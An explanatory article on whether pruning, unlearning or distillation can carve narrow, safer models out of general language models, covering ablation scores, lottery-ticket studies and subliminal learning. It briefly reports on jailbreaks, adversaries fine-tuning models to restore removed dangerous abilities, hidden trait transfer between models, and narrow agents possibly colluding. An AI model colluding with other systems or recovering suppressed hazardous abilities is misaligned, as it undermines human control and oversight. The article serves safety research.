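# Could narrow subnetworks carved out of general AI models make safer, restricted systems?

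## What does it mean to carve a narrow model out of a general one?

Most AI models that write code, translate documents or answer medical questions are general models. A company trains one large neural network on a very broad collection of text, and the same network handles all of these jobs and thousands of others. Carving is a proposed way to turn such a network into a narrow one. An engineer picks a domain, such as writing Python, works out which parts of the network that domain depends on, and discards the rest, leaving a subnetwork of the original. The hope is that this subnetwork would write Python about as well as the original but be unable to do much else, including anything dangerous.

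How realistic it is to carve out a narrow model depends on how trained networks store their abilities, so we start with the parts an engineer could cut.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. The numbers it learns during training are called weights. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that everything a model knows is stored in its weights. A language model's input is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its output is a probability for every possible next token.

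A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear rule such as turning negative values into zero, and passes the result on through further weights. Neurons are arranged in layers. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head as fetching relevant information from earlier tokens and adding it to the model's representation of the current one. The second is a feed-forward network of neurons, which processes each token's representation separately. Feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a model's weights, so they are an obvious place to cut.

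Both halves add their output to a running total, the residual stream, without erasing what was already there. This makes cutting feasible, because if an engineer deletes a head or a neuron, later layers still receive the total with one term missing.

Mixture-of-experts models have a coarser kind of part, called an expert. A layer contains many experts, each a small feed-forward network, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *RAZOR* (2026), a paper on deleting experts, tests its method on four such models, including GLM-4.7-Flash, whose router selects 4 of 64 experts, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router selects 8 of 256. Nothing in the design forces experts to match subjects such as Python, even though they look like ready-made pieces to carve out.

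The loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific set of examples after the main training has finished.

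### Pruning and the ablation score

Pruning means deleting components, usually those that score lowest on some measure of importance. A mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, records which components are kept. The choice of measure matters a good deal, and a natural one for carving comes from *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which studies whether general networks can become small specialised ones.

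Their score rests on ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a model, and let $\theta_g^*$ be the same weights after setting those of one component $g$ to zero. The component might be a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights. Write $L_N(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on the kept domain, the narrow task or data on which the carved model should stay good. The ablation score is the absolute change in that average when the component goes:

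$$s_g = \left|L_N(\theta_g^*) - L_N(\theta)\right|$$

An engineer runs the model on many Python files, then runs it again with one neuron switched off and records how much the average loss changes. After repeating this for every neuron, the engineer deletes neurons, starting with those that changed the loss least, until the network is as small as intended.

For a large model, a separate set of runs for every neuron takes too long. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the score from the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight. Multiplying each slope by the distance from the weight's present value to zero, and adding up over the component, gives a predicted change in loss:

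$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\frac{\partial L_N}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta_g^* - \theta)\right|$$

A single gradient computation estimates the effect of removing each component. These estimates can be inaccurate because the slope measured at one point may change as a component is reduced to zero. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, they correlated only moderately with the true ablation scores.

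A toy example shows what the score does and where it has problems. Suppose a network has four neurons and two abilities, Python and chemistry. Neuron A is used only for Python, B for both, and C and D almost only for chemistry. With all four neurons on, the loss is 0.50 on each task.

| Neuron switched off | Python loss | Ablation score on Python | Chemistry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
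| A | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

An engineer who wants a Python model of half the size deletes D and then C, which gives the mask 1, 1, 0, 0. If the effects simply add up, the Python loss rises only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.56. The chemistry loss rises sharply to 1.60, but it would be 2.10 if the network had no chemistry left. Neuron B accounts for the difference. Deleting B too would raise the chemistry loss to 2.10, but it would also raise the Python loss to 1.16. No mask over these four neurons keeps Python intact and removes chemistry completely. Here a single shared neuron limits separability, meaning how far an engineer can remove one ability without harming another.

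Neurons like B are common in real networks. Interpretability researchers call them polysemantic, because they respond to a wide variety of unrelated inputs.

The toy example also assumes that the effects add up, which may not hold in practice. If C and D each held a copy of the same Python routine, switching off either one alone would change nothing, because the other copy would still work, so both would score close to zero. Pruning would then delete both, and the model would get worse at Python. Partly for this reason, engineers usually follow pruning with recovery training, which is more training on the kept domain to repair the damage.

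The formula has no term for chemistry. The score justifies deleting C and D because the model doesn't need them for Python, but it doesn't show what they were for or what else B can do.

### Keeping one ability and removing one ability

Most research on removing abilities from trained models is called machine unlearning, and most of it starts with a list of things to remove, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Carving starts with a list of things to keep. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between specifying "what to forget" and specifying only "what to retain". Anything nobody thought to list stays in the model under the first approach but should be removed under the second.

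Keeping only one ability could make a model considerably safer than removing one, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Even a good list may not be enough, since dangerous abilities can emerge from beneficial elements, a problem that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats as basic to the field. For example, a model that has lost the hazardous facts on a list might still combine ordinary chemistry and planning in dangerous ways.

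The larger promise is also much harder to check. An evaluator can test whether a model has lost its knowledge of pathogens by asking questions about pathogens, but testing whether it has lost everything except Python would take questions about every other subject, because a model that fails on a hundred subjects may still do well on the next. The kept domain is also hard to define, since Python files contain English comments, arithmetic, and the subject matter of whatever they compute. A model needs some chemistry to write a good simulation of a chemical reactor, and somebody has to decide whether that chemistry belongs to the kept domain.

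A model that refuses most requests can look narrow from the outside. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to accept one type of request, such as judging whether a review is positive, and to refuse all others, including types absent from the training data. They call this scoping. It suits a shop that wants its assistant to stop giving coding advice, but it is meant to change which requests the model answers, and the model may still be able to answer the others.

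Pruning for efficiency is different again, because its goal is a cheaper model rather than a restricted one. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) reports scores for both general capability, on tests such as grade-school mathematics, and the specialist domain after pruning away 25% of the model. A high general score is good news for someone who wants a cheaper model, but it is a sign that the model has not been successfully restricted. Many encouraging results in the pruning literature need to be reinterpreted in this way when the goal is restriction.

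### The safety case for narrow systems

Michaud and colleagues give several reasons for wanting narrow models. Such models may have fewer of the capabilities that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their mechanisms may also be easier to understand, and their properties easier to verify. A more speculative reason is that an economy of narrow tools might carry less risk of humans losing control than an economy of general agents, because operating independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

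That last idea comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler describes advanced AI as a large set of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. Translation is a clear example, since the system takes in text, returns text, and is then finished. Developers can test each component separately, limit the information it receives, control what it retains between tasks, and use other systems to check its work.

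Drexler's report supports carving only in part, though. In one chapter, he argues that bounding a task does not require bounding knowledge. A translation system gets better the more it knows about history, chemistry and psychology, and on his view it remains safe because training focuses all that knowledge on translating. If he is right, carving removes knowledge that a well-designed service could safely keep. Drexler also expects structured systems to be composed from separate components, and warns against thinking of them as a unitary system that someone has partitioned, which is a fair description of a carved model. He also acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could empower bad actors.

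The point about translation seems to be a strong answer to worries that a system will pursue goals of its own, but a weaker one to worries about misuse. Someone who obtains the weights of a translator with expert knowledge of chemistry doesn't have to use it for translation, and fine-tuning may turn that knowledge to other purposes. The case for removing the knowledge itself rests mostly on situations like this.

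More recent work treats generality as one of several sources of danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that risk generally rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would be autonomous and highly competent, yet would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it can only drive. To limit generality, however, the document discusses curating the training data and unlearning particular high-risk domains. A model that has unlearned virology is still nearly as general as before, whereas carving would target generality much more directly.

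*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways to make a narrow agent. One is to train it on a limited dataset for one task. The other is to distill it from a generalist, which means training a new network to imitate the generalist's outputs. Carving a subnetwork out of the generalist would be another way. The paper suggests that narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limits make the risk of losing control small enough, but it cautions that they could still collude with one another.

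None of these arguments covers dangers within the domain that the narrow model keeps. A model that writes Python at a professional level can presumably write malicious Python, and removing its knowledge of chemistry will not change that.

### Three claims a carved model must satisfy

The safety case applies only to a model that really is narrow. Calling a carved model narrow involves three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

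The carved model has to perform well on the domain it is meant to keep, after recovery training if necessary, because a network that has lost all its abilities is harmless but useless.

*It cannot do other things.* The model should score low on everything outside the kept domain because it lacks the ability, not because it was trained to refuse.

*The lost abilities are hard to restore.* Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to try to bring back a removed ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a "gold standard" that restoring the ability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. A retraining test measures this difficulty by training the restricted model briefly on the removed domain and tracking how fast the ability returns. The claim needs evidence beyond the model's ordinary behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*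 (2025) found that even models whose behaviour matched an ideal reference model kept latent abilities that an adversary could draw out.

Sasaki and colleagues narrow a model to medicine without deleting any part of it. They retrain the whole model on medical instructions while pushing its predictions on text it has generated towards equal probabilities for every token, so that its output outside medicine is useless. When the output comes close enough to equal probabilities, the system returns a fixed refusal.

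On the smallest Llama model the researchers tried, average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%, while the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) fell from 52.5% to zero. Outside medicine, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0.5% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 58.6% to 41.1% on a set of easy science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Many of the general requests that the model still answered were close to medicine, such as questions about health or biology. Fine-tuning a model treated in this way on only 400 general-purpose examples was enough to make attacks succeed about 40% of the time. Deleting components might have a more lasting effect than retraining them, but that needs a separate test.

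Such tests are still unusual, though *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does score retained performance, removal, and removal after adversarial fine-tuning separately. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their pruned language models only on Python, the domain they kept. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a carved model can perform its intended task, but not about whether other abilities were removed or whether the removal withstands adversarial fine-tuning.

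They also name what may be the deepest uncertainty about the idea. A general model might owe its breadth to a huge collection of circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that each account for its behaviour on a particular task. In that case an engineer could in principle move the Python circuits into a smaller network and leave the others behind. But the breadth might instead come from something more like a single algorithm that the model applies to every subject. Then the claims would conflict, because whatever made the carved model good at Python would also be most of what it needed to become good at something else.

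## Why start from a general model instead of training a narrow one?

An engineer who wants a Python model could train a small network only on Python files instead of carving one out of a general model. Its training data would include no chemistry textbooks, so there would be much less to remove. But the most competent systems in almost any domain are general ones, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Developers who want a specialist model usually fine-tune a general one. They do this partly for convenience, since one general model can serve many purposes, but some skills may also be hard for a network to learn from narrow data.

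### A skill that narrow data doesn't teach

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this could happen. It uses parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Each input starts with control bits, which switch subtasks on or off, followed by task bits, which hold the data. Each subtask has a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and no two subtasks share a position. The correct answer is the parity of all the task bits that belong to the subtasks switched on. The network has to learn from examples which positions belong to which subtask.

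Suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits. Subtask A uses positions 1, 5 and 6, B uses 2, 4 and 9, and C uses 3, 7 and 8. For the task bits 101101000, the answers are as follows.

| Control bits | Subtasks on | Bits to read | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | C | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | A, B and C | all nine | 4 | 0 |

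The problem in the last row is composite, and the others are atomic. A network could solve the composite problem by counting the ones among all nine bits. It could also find the parity of the three atomic answers, 0, 1 and 1, which gives the same result, 0. This shortcut always works because the subtasks never share a bit.

The main experiment used four subtasks, each of which depended on 4 of 64 task bits, and a composite task that depended on 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five tasks, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion samples, even though they saw more composite examples than the networks that learned it from the mixture, where only a fifth of the data was composite.

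Parity is hard to learn because finding only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy. A network that had found 15 of the 16 would still be right only half the time, since the missing bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose 4. Atomic examples let a network find each small set separately and then combine just four values.

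Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks do this in stages, with one hidden layer computing the atomic parities and the next combining them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one. Computing in stages is probably not the full explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite task.

The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects of similar strength. They also note that many domains allow narrow training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a broad corpus of text. The parity task is unusual because its narrow data contain no easy cases. A collection of Python files includes ten-line scripts as well as compilers, so training on Python alone would still provide something like a curriculum. The result seems more relevant to domains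 whose basic skills mostly appear outside their own data.

### Narrow models trained from scratch

Weather forecasting is a good counterexample because it is a valuable job that a narrow network can do very well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) put a machine-learning system called AIFS into operation in February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS outperforms the centre's physics-based model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range. ECMWF trained the version that produces ensembles of forecasts on 38 years of reconstructed past weather and eight years of its own operational analyses. However, this comparison was with a physical simulation, not a general AI model.

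Code completion offers a closer comparison. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters (weights) that the software company JetBrains trained from scratch to complete code in its editors. Training took about two weeks on 256 GPUs and used about 4 trillion tokens, almost all of them code. On JetBrains' own benchmark, the best version scored 0.69 on a measure of how much of a suggestion matches the real code before the first wrong line. The best of the other open code models, which was larger, scored 0.62.

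Mellum did less well on public benchmarks. On one that tests filling gaps in Python functions, the same version solved 54% of the problems, against 75% for the strongest competitor. Another includes hints in ordinary language with many of its problems, and Pavlichenko and colleagues explain that a model trained on so little text can't make full use of them. They had included Wikipedia in the training data so that Mellum could complete comments and strings, which means even this narrow model needed some general knowledge.

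Breadth also helped within the domain, though not consistently. In the last stage of training, the researchers compared a version specialised in Python with one that covered many programming languages. The multi-language version scored higher on Python in JetBrains' benchmark, 0.68 against 0.64, but the Python version did slightly better on the public gap-filling test. Even where breadth helped, the effect was much weaker than in the parity result.

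How much a general start is worth depends on how much data the narrow domain has. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python from scratch and others on ordinary text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match one that started with text. When Python was scarce, this amount followed a simple formula:

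$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python that the text-trained model saw, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $k$ is a constant. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training on text was worth about a thousand times as much Python as the model saw. But the formula implies that this multiplier, $D_T/D_F$, falls by a factor of between six and seven each time $D_F$ grows tenfold.

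When Python data was abundant, the smallest models did better trained from scratch than trained on text first. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training on text had left these models' weights in a state that adapted badly to Python, though larger models may behave differently. Starting from a general model therefore seems most useful for a domain with little data. For Python, which has plenty, the case for it depends more on cost.

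### Pruning compared with the alternatives

Michaud and colleagues directly compared the resources each method needed in two experiments. One used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the ability to be kept was recognising even digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each method had to produce a network that reached 97% accuracy on even digits, and the researchers recorded how many neurons and training examples this took.

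They tried two kinds of pruning. One deletes the neurons with the lowest estimated ablation scores, then applies recovery training. The other adds a penalty during training that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, and removes the neuron once its weights are small enough. For a given network size, both needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Aggressive pruning was also the only approach that consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

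The other experiment used language models, with Python documents from GitHub as the kept domain. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, removing 50% to 95% of the neurons in its feed-forward networks and 50% to 90% of the dimensions of its residual stream, then gave it recovery training on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of nine sizes on Python alone, and distilled a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, into new networks using the same kind of text. The pruned models needed less data and fewer parameters than either alternative to reach a given loss on Python. Michaud and colleagues present this finding as tentative, partly because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model, which would probably have improved all the models.

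The comparison doesn't count the data that Meta used to train Llama. That is fair for an engineer who already has a general model, as the researchers assume. Llama's original training also helps explain the result. The distilled networks learned from a general model's outputs but started with random weights, while the pruned ones started with weights that already worked. Even deleting components at random did about as well after enough recovery training, so much of the saving seems to come from starting with trained weights.

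Neither experiment tested abilities outside the kept domain, so it is unclear whether the pruned digit networks could still recognise an excluded digit such as 7. These abilities could survive in the same inherited weights that make pruning efficient.

### Distillation into fresh weights

Distillation is a way to avoid reusing those weights. The student network starts with random weights and learns only by imitating the teacher's outputs, so it has no obvious way to learn an ability that never shows in those outputs.

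*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this with small models. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter network on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They trained another network on the English alone to represent perfect removal. Then they trained two students to imitate the English-only network. One started as the bilingual network and the other from random weights, and both ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher.

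The researchers then retrained both students on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. At every rate, the student that had started as the bilingual network relearned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights relearned it at about the speed of the network that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the students were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Since the two students behaved alike before retraining, the difference must have come from what remained in their weights.

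A developer normally has no perfect network to imitate. The researchers therefore suppressed the unwanted ability in the original model with an existing unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network. They tried three unlearning methods, and distillation made all of them harder to reverse. In some cases the distilled models relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

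The quality of the teacher mattered, however. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on the skills to remove. The weakest method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained from that teacher was less resistant to retraining.

These experiments remove one named ability and keep the rest, which is the reverse of carving. To make a Python-only model this way, a developer could suppress everything except Python in the teacher, much as Sasaki and colleagues did for medicine, and then distill the result. Distilling an ordinary general model on Python text alone, as in the Llama comparison, would be simpler, but a teacher's outputs on one subject can carry information about others.

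### What a student can still inherit

In the usual form of distillation, the student sees soft labels, meaning the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made these labels more informative with a setting called the temperature, $T$. If the teacher gives each answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

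$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the student can see which wrong answers the teacher considered nearly right.

Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier into a student model without showing the student any 3s. At first the student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its built-in bias towards answering 3 was too low. After the researchers raised that one number, it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's ratings of how much other digits resembled one. Michaud and colleagues used the same distillation method for their even-digit students, which makes the lack of a test on odd digits more important.

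Soft labels can carry facts that follow no pattern, as well as resemblances like those between digits. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a teacher memorise which of three random labels went with each point on a plane. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the labels themselves got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while students trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50% right. In some larger experiments, students recovered the withheld facts perfectly.

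This leakage depended strongly on the temperature, and the withheld points were of the same kind as the ones the students saw. The result falls far short of showing that a student could learn virology from a teacher's predictions about Python. Still, narrowing the text a student sees does not guarantee a narrow student, so suppressing the unwanted abilities in the teacher first looks like a sensible precaution.

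In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than before. In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and student had the same starting weights, but failed when they were initialised independently.

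A simplified calculation shows why shared weights would matter. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

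$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes differ from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later studies disagree about when this effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights and appeared only with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with this kind of training. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) produced it while training all the weights of a small model, and also between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data.

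Sharing a starting model still made a large difference for students trained on numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model when students were trained on soft labels. Distillation into fresh weights normally uses soft labels, so different starting weights may offer less protection than the original result suggested.

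There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The traits were mostly preferences for animals, which are very different from the ability to design a pathogen. Tang and colleagues also found that students very early in training acquired almost nothing from their teachers. That is somewhat reassuring about starting from random weights, although a student that learns everything from its teacher is soon no longer untrained.

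### Cost against inheritance

Carving is cheaper, and fresh weights inherit less. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also explores the options in between, with a method called UNDO that damages a suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. If $\theta$ stands for the suppressed model's weights and $R$ for random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta R$$

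The number $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network remains, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, while $\alpha = 1$ with $\beta = 1$ gives a fresh start. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that higher values of $\alpha$ made the removed ability harder to restore but also meant the repair took more computation. For removing Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, but removing arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method produced a model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

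Results were less impressive when the researchers applied UNDO to a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting restoration and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used.

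Repairing a model fully could therefore take a lot of computation, although an existing teacher helps. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training for models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient if a teacher already existed or would be used to train several students, but only up to an amount of computation that grew with the student's size. They recommend training the student directly if a developer needs only one and has no teacher.

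Like UNDO, pruning followed by recovery training damages a network and then repairs it, but pruning leaves the surviving weights as they were, while UNDO disturbs all of them. A model that has lost 95% of its neurons might keep so little of its old abilities that it resembles an untrained network, or the remaining 5% might be enough for it to relearn them quickly. Retraining the model on the removed domains would show which is true.

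## What do lottery-ticket studies show about subnetworks?

Recovery training normally starts from the values that the surviving weights already have. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) asked whether a pruned network could instead learn from scratch. Researchers could already delete over 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but networks that sparse usually learned poorly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin found some that learned well, and called them winning tickets. Their result has since inspired claims that large models contain ready-made subnetworks for particular behaviours. Carving a narrow system out of a general model would require something close to this.

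### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

The procedure has four steps.

1. Give a network random starting weights, $\theta_0$, and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that are now closest to zero, and record the survivors in a mask $m$.
4. Rewind the survivors to their values in the saved copy, then train them again with the deleted weights fixed at zero.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated this over many rounds. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each time leaves about 21% after seven rounds.

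The final training run starts from $m \odot \theta_0$, the initial weights $\theta_0$ multiplied entry by entry by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network has a mask that keeps only a small fraction of its weights and still lets this run match the original network's accuracy in no more training steps.

On the MNIST digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the original network's 266,000 weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and one with only 3.6% did about as well as the full network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, three other networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of their weights remained. The starting values mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept the 21% mask for MNIST but drew new random weights, the subnetwork took 2.5 times as long to reach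 its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

The hypothesis is about which subnetworks can be trained, and it doesn't cover where a trained network's skills are located. A winning ticket starts with random weights and learns to recognise digits only in the final training run. Frankle and Carbin found that its weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the explanation that they happened to start near their final values. They also conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork, but said they had not shown this.

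### Rewinding in larger networks

The original procedure failed on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tried it on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The subnetworks reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely better than random pruning (73.1%).

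Rewinding the weights to a point slightly after the start of training solved the problem. For ResNet-50, this point came 5.5% of the way through. To explain why, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same point, showing them the examples in different orders. They then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the error stayed flat across the blends, both copies had settled in the same low-error region. The heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they started from a point where both copies settled in the same region.

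Frankle and colleagues call these subnetworks "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets because they no longer start from random weights. They inherit something from the full network's early training. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) mentions one hypothesis, that they already lie in the same low-loss region as the trained full network, but notes that the mechanism is not fully understood. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a later variant that doesn't rewind the weights and restarts only the schedule that sets the size of each training step. This is very close to ordinary pruning with recovery training. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open issues.

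### Tickets that transfer between tasks

If a mask picked out only the parts that one task needs, the subnetwork should be worse at learning other tasks. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this by finding tickets on one image dataset and training them on another. They replaced only the final layer, because the datasets had different numbers of classes.

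Morcos and colleagues used six datasets, including photographs of clothing, house numbers and places. Tickets from the two largest, ImageNet and Places365, learned every dataset nearly as well as tickets found on that dataset. Variety seemed to matter as well as size, since CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better than CIFAR-10 tickets. Both datasets have 50,000 training images and differ mainly in that CIFAR-100 has more classes. Tickets from large, varied datasets seem to be good starting points for learning about images in general. However, the experiments transferred starting weights rather than learned features, so they don't show which abilities a trained network would keep after carving.

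Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, came closer to carving a subnetwork out of a general model. They used BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, and reset the weights in each subnetwork to their values after general training on text. Depending on the task, they found subnetworks with between 10% and 60% of the weights that performed about as well as the full model after fine-tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a subnetwork with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, against 82.4% for the full model.

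At this size, most masks looked specific to their task. Only three of the eleven tasks produced masks that could replace the masks of more than two other tasks without a drop in performance. But the drops were often small. With a drop of up to 2.5 points allowed, seven of the masks transferred to at least half of the other tasks.

Transfer also depended more on the amount of data than on the type of task. The mask from a task with 640 training examples transferred to no other task, while the MNLI mask, from about 393,000 examples, transferred to four. Chen and colleagues saw no sign that similar tasks could share masks, as they should if the masks had isolated skills. The mask from BERT's original training task, filling in missing words, worked for every task. Some of the apparent narrowness may therefore come from small datasets giving a poor estimate of which weights are useful.

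Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, deliberately built bad subnetworks. They first pruned whole attention heads and feed-forward networks from BERT while keeping at least 90% of its performance on a task. They built a second subnetwork of the same size from the discarded components, adding randomly chosen components from the first subnetwork if there weren't enough. They then reset the second subnetwork to BERT's pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it on the same task.

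The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 across nine language tasks. A similar subnetwork with random weights scored 0.52 after the same training, and always giving the most common answer scored 0.42. The bad subnetworks did worse than the good ones but still kept a lot that was useful for the tasks they were chosen to be bad at. The choice of good parts was also unstable. Across five runs that differed only in the random starting values of a small final layer, agreement about which heads to keep was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

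There are two reasons for caution. The good subnetworks mostly contained more than half of the model, so the bad ones had to reuse some of the same parts. Also, when Prasanna and colleagues pruned individual weights instead of whole heads and feed-forward networks, the bad subnetworks averaged only 0.51, no better than random weights.

Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning could teach a subnetwork carved out for Python many things that its mask was not chosen to keep. Similarly, recovery training restored Python ability in the Llama models that Michaud and colleagues pruned at random.

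### Masks on untrained networks

In all of these experiments, the subnetwork learns its task after pruning. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that some of the learning happens when the mask is chosen. They trained a network on MNIST, made a mask to keep the weights that were largest after training, and applied it to the original random weights without further training. The masked network classified nearly 40% of digits correctly, compared with about 10%, or chance, for an untrained network without the mask.

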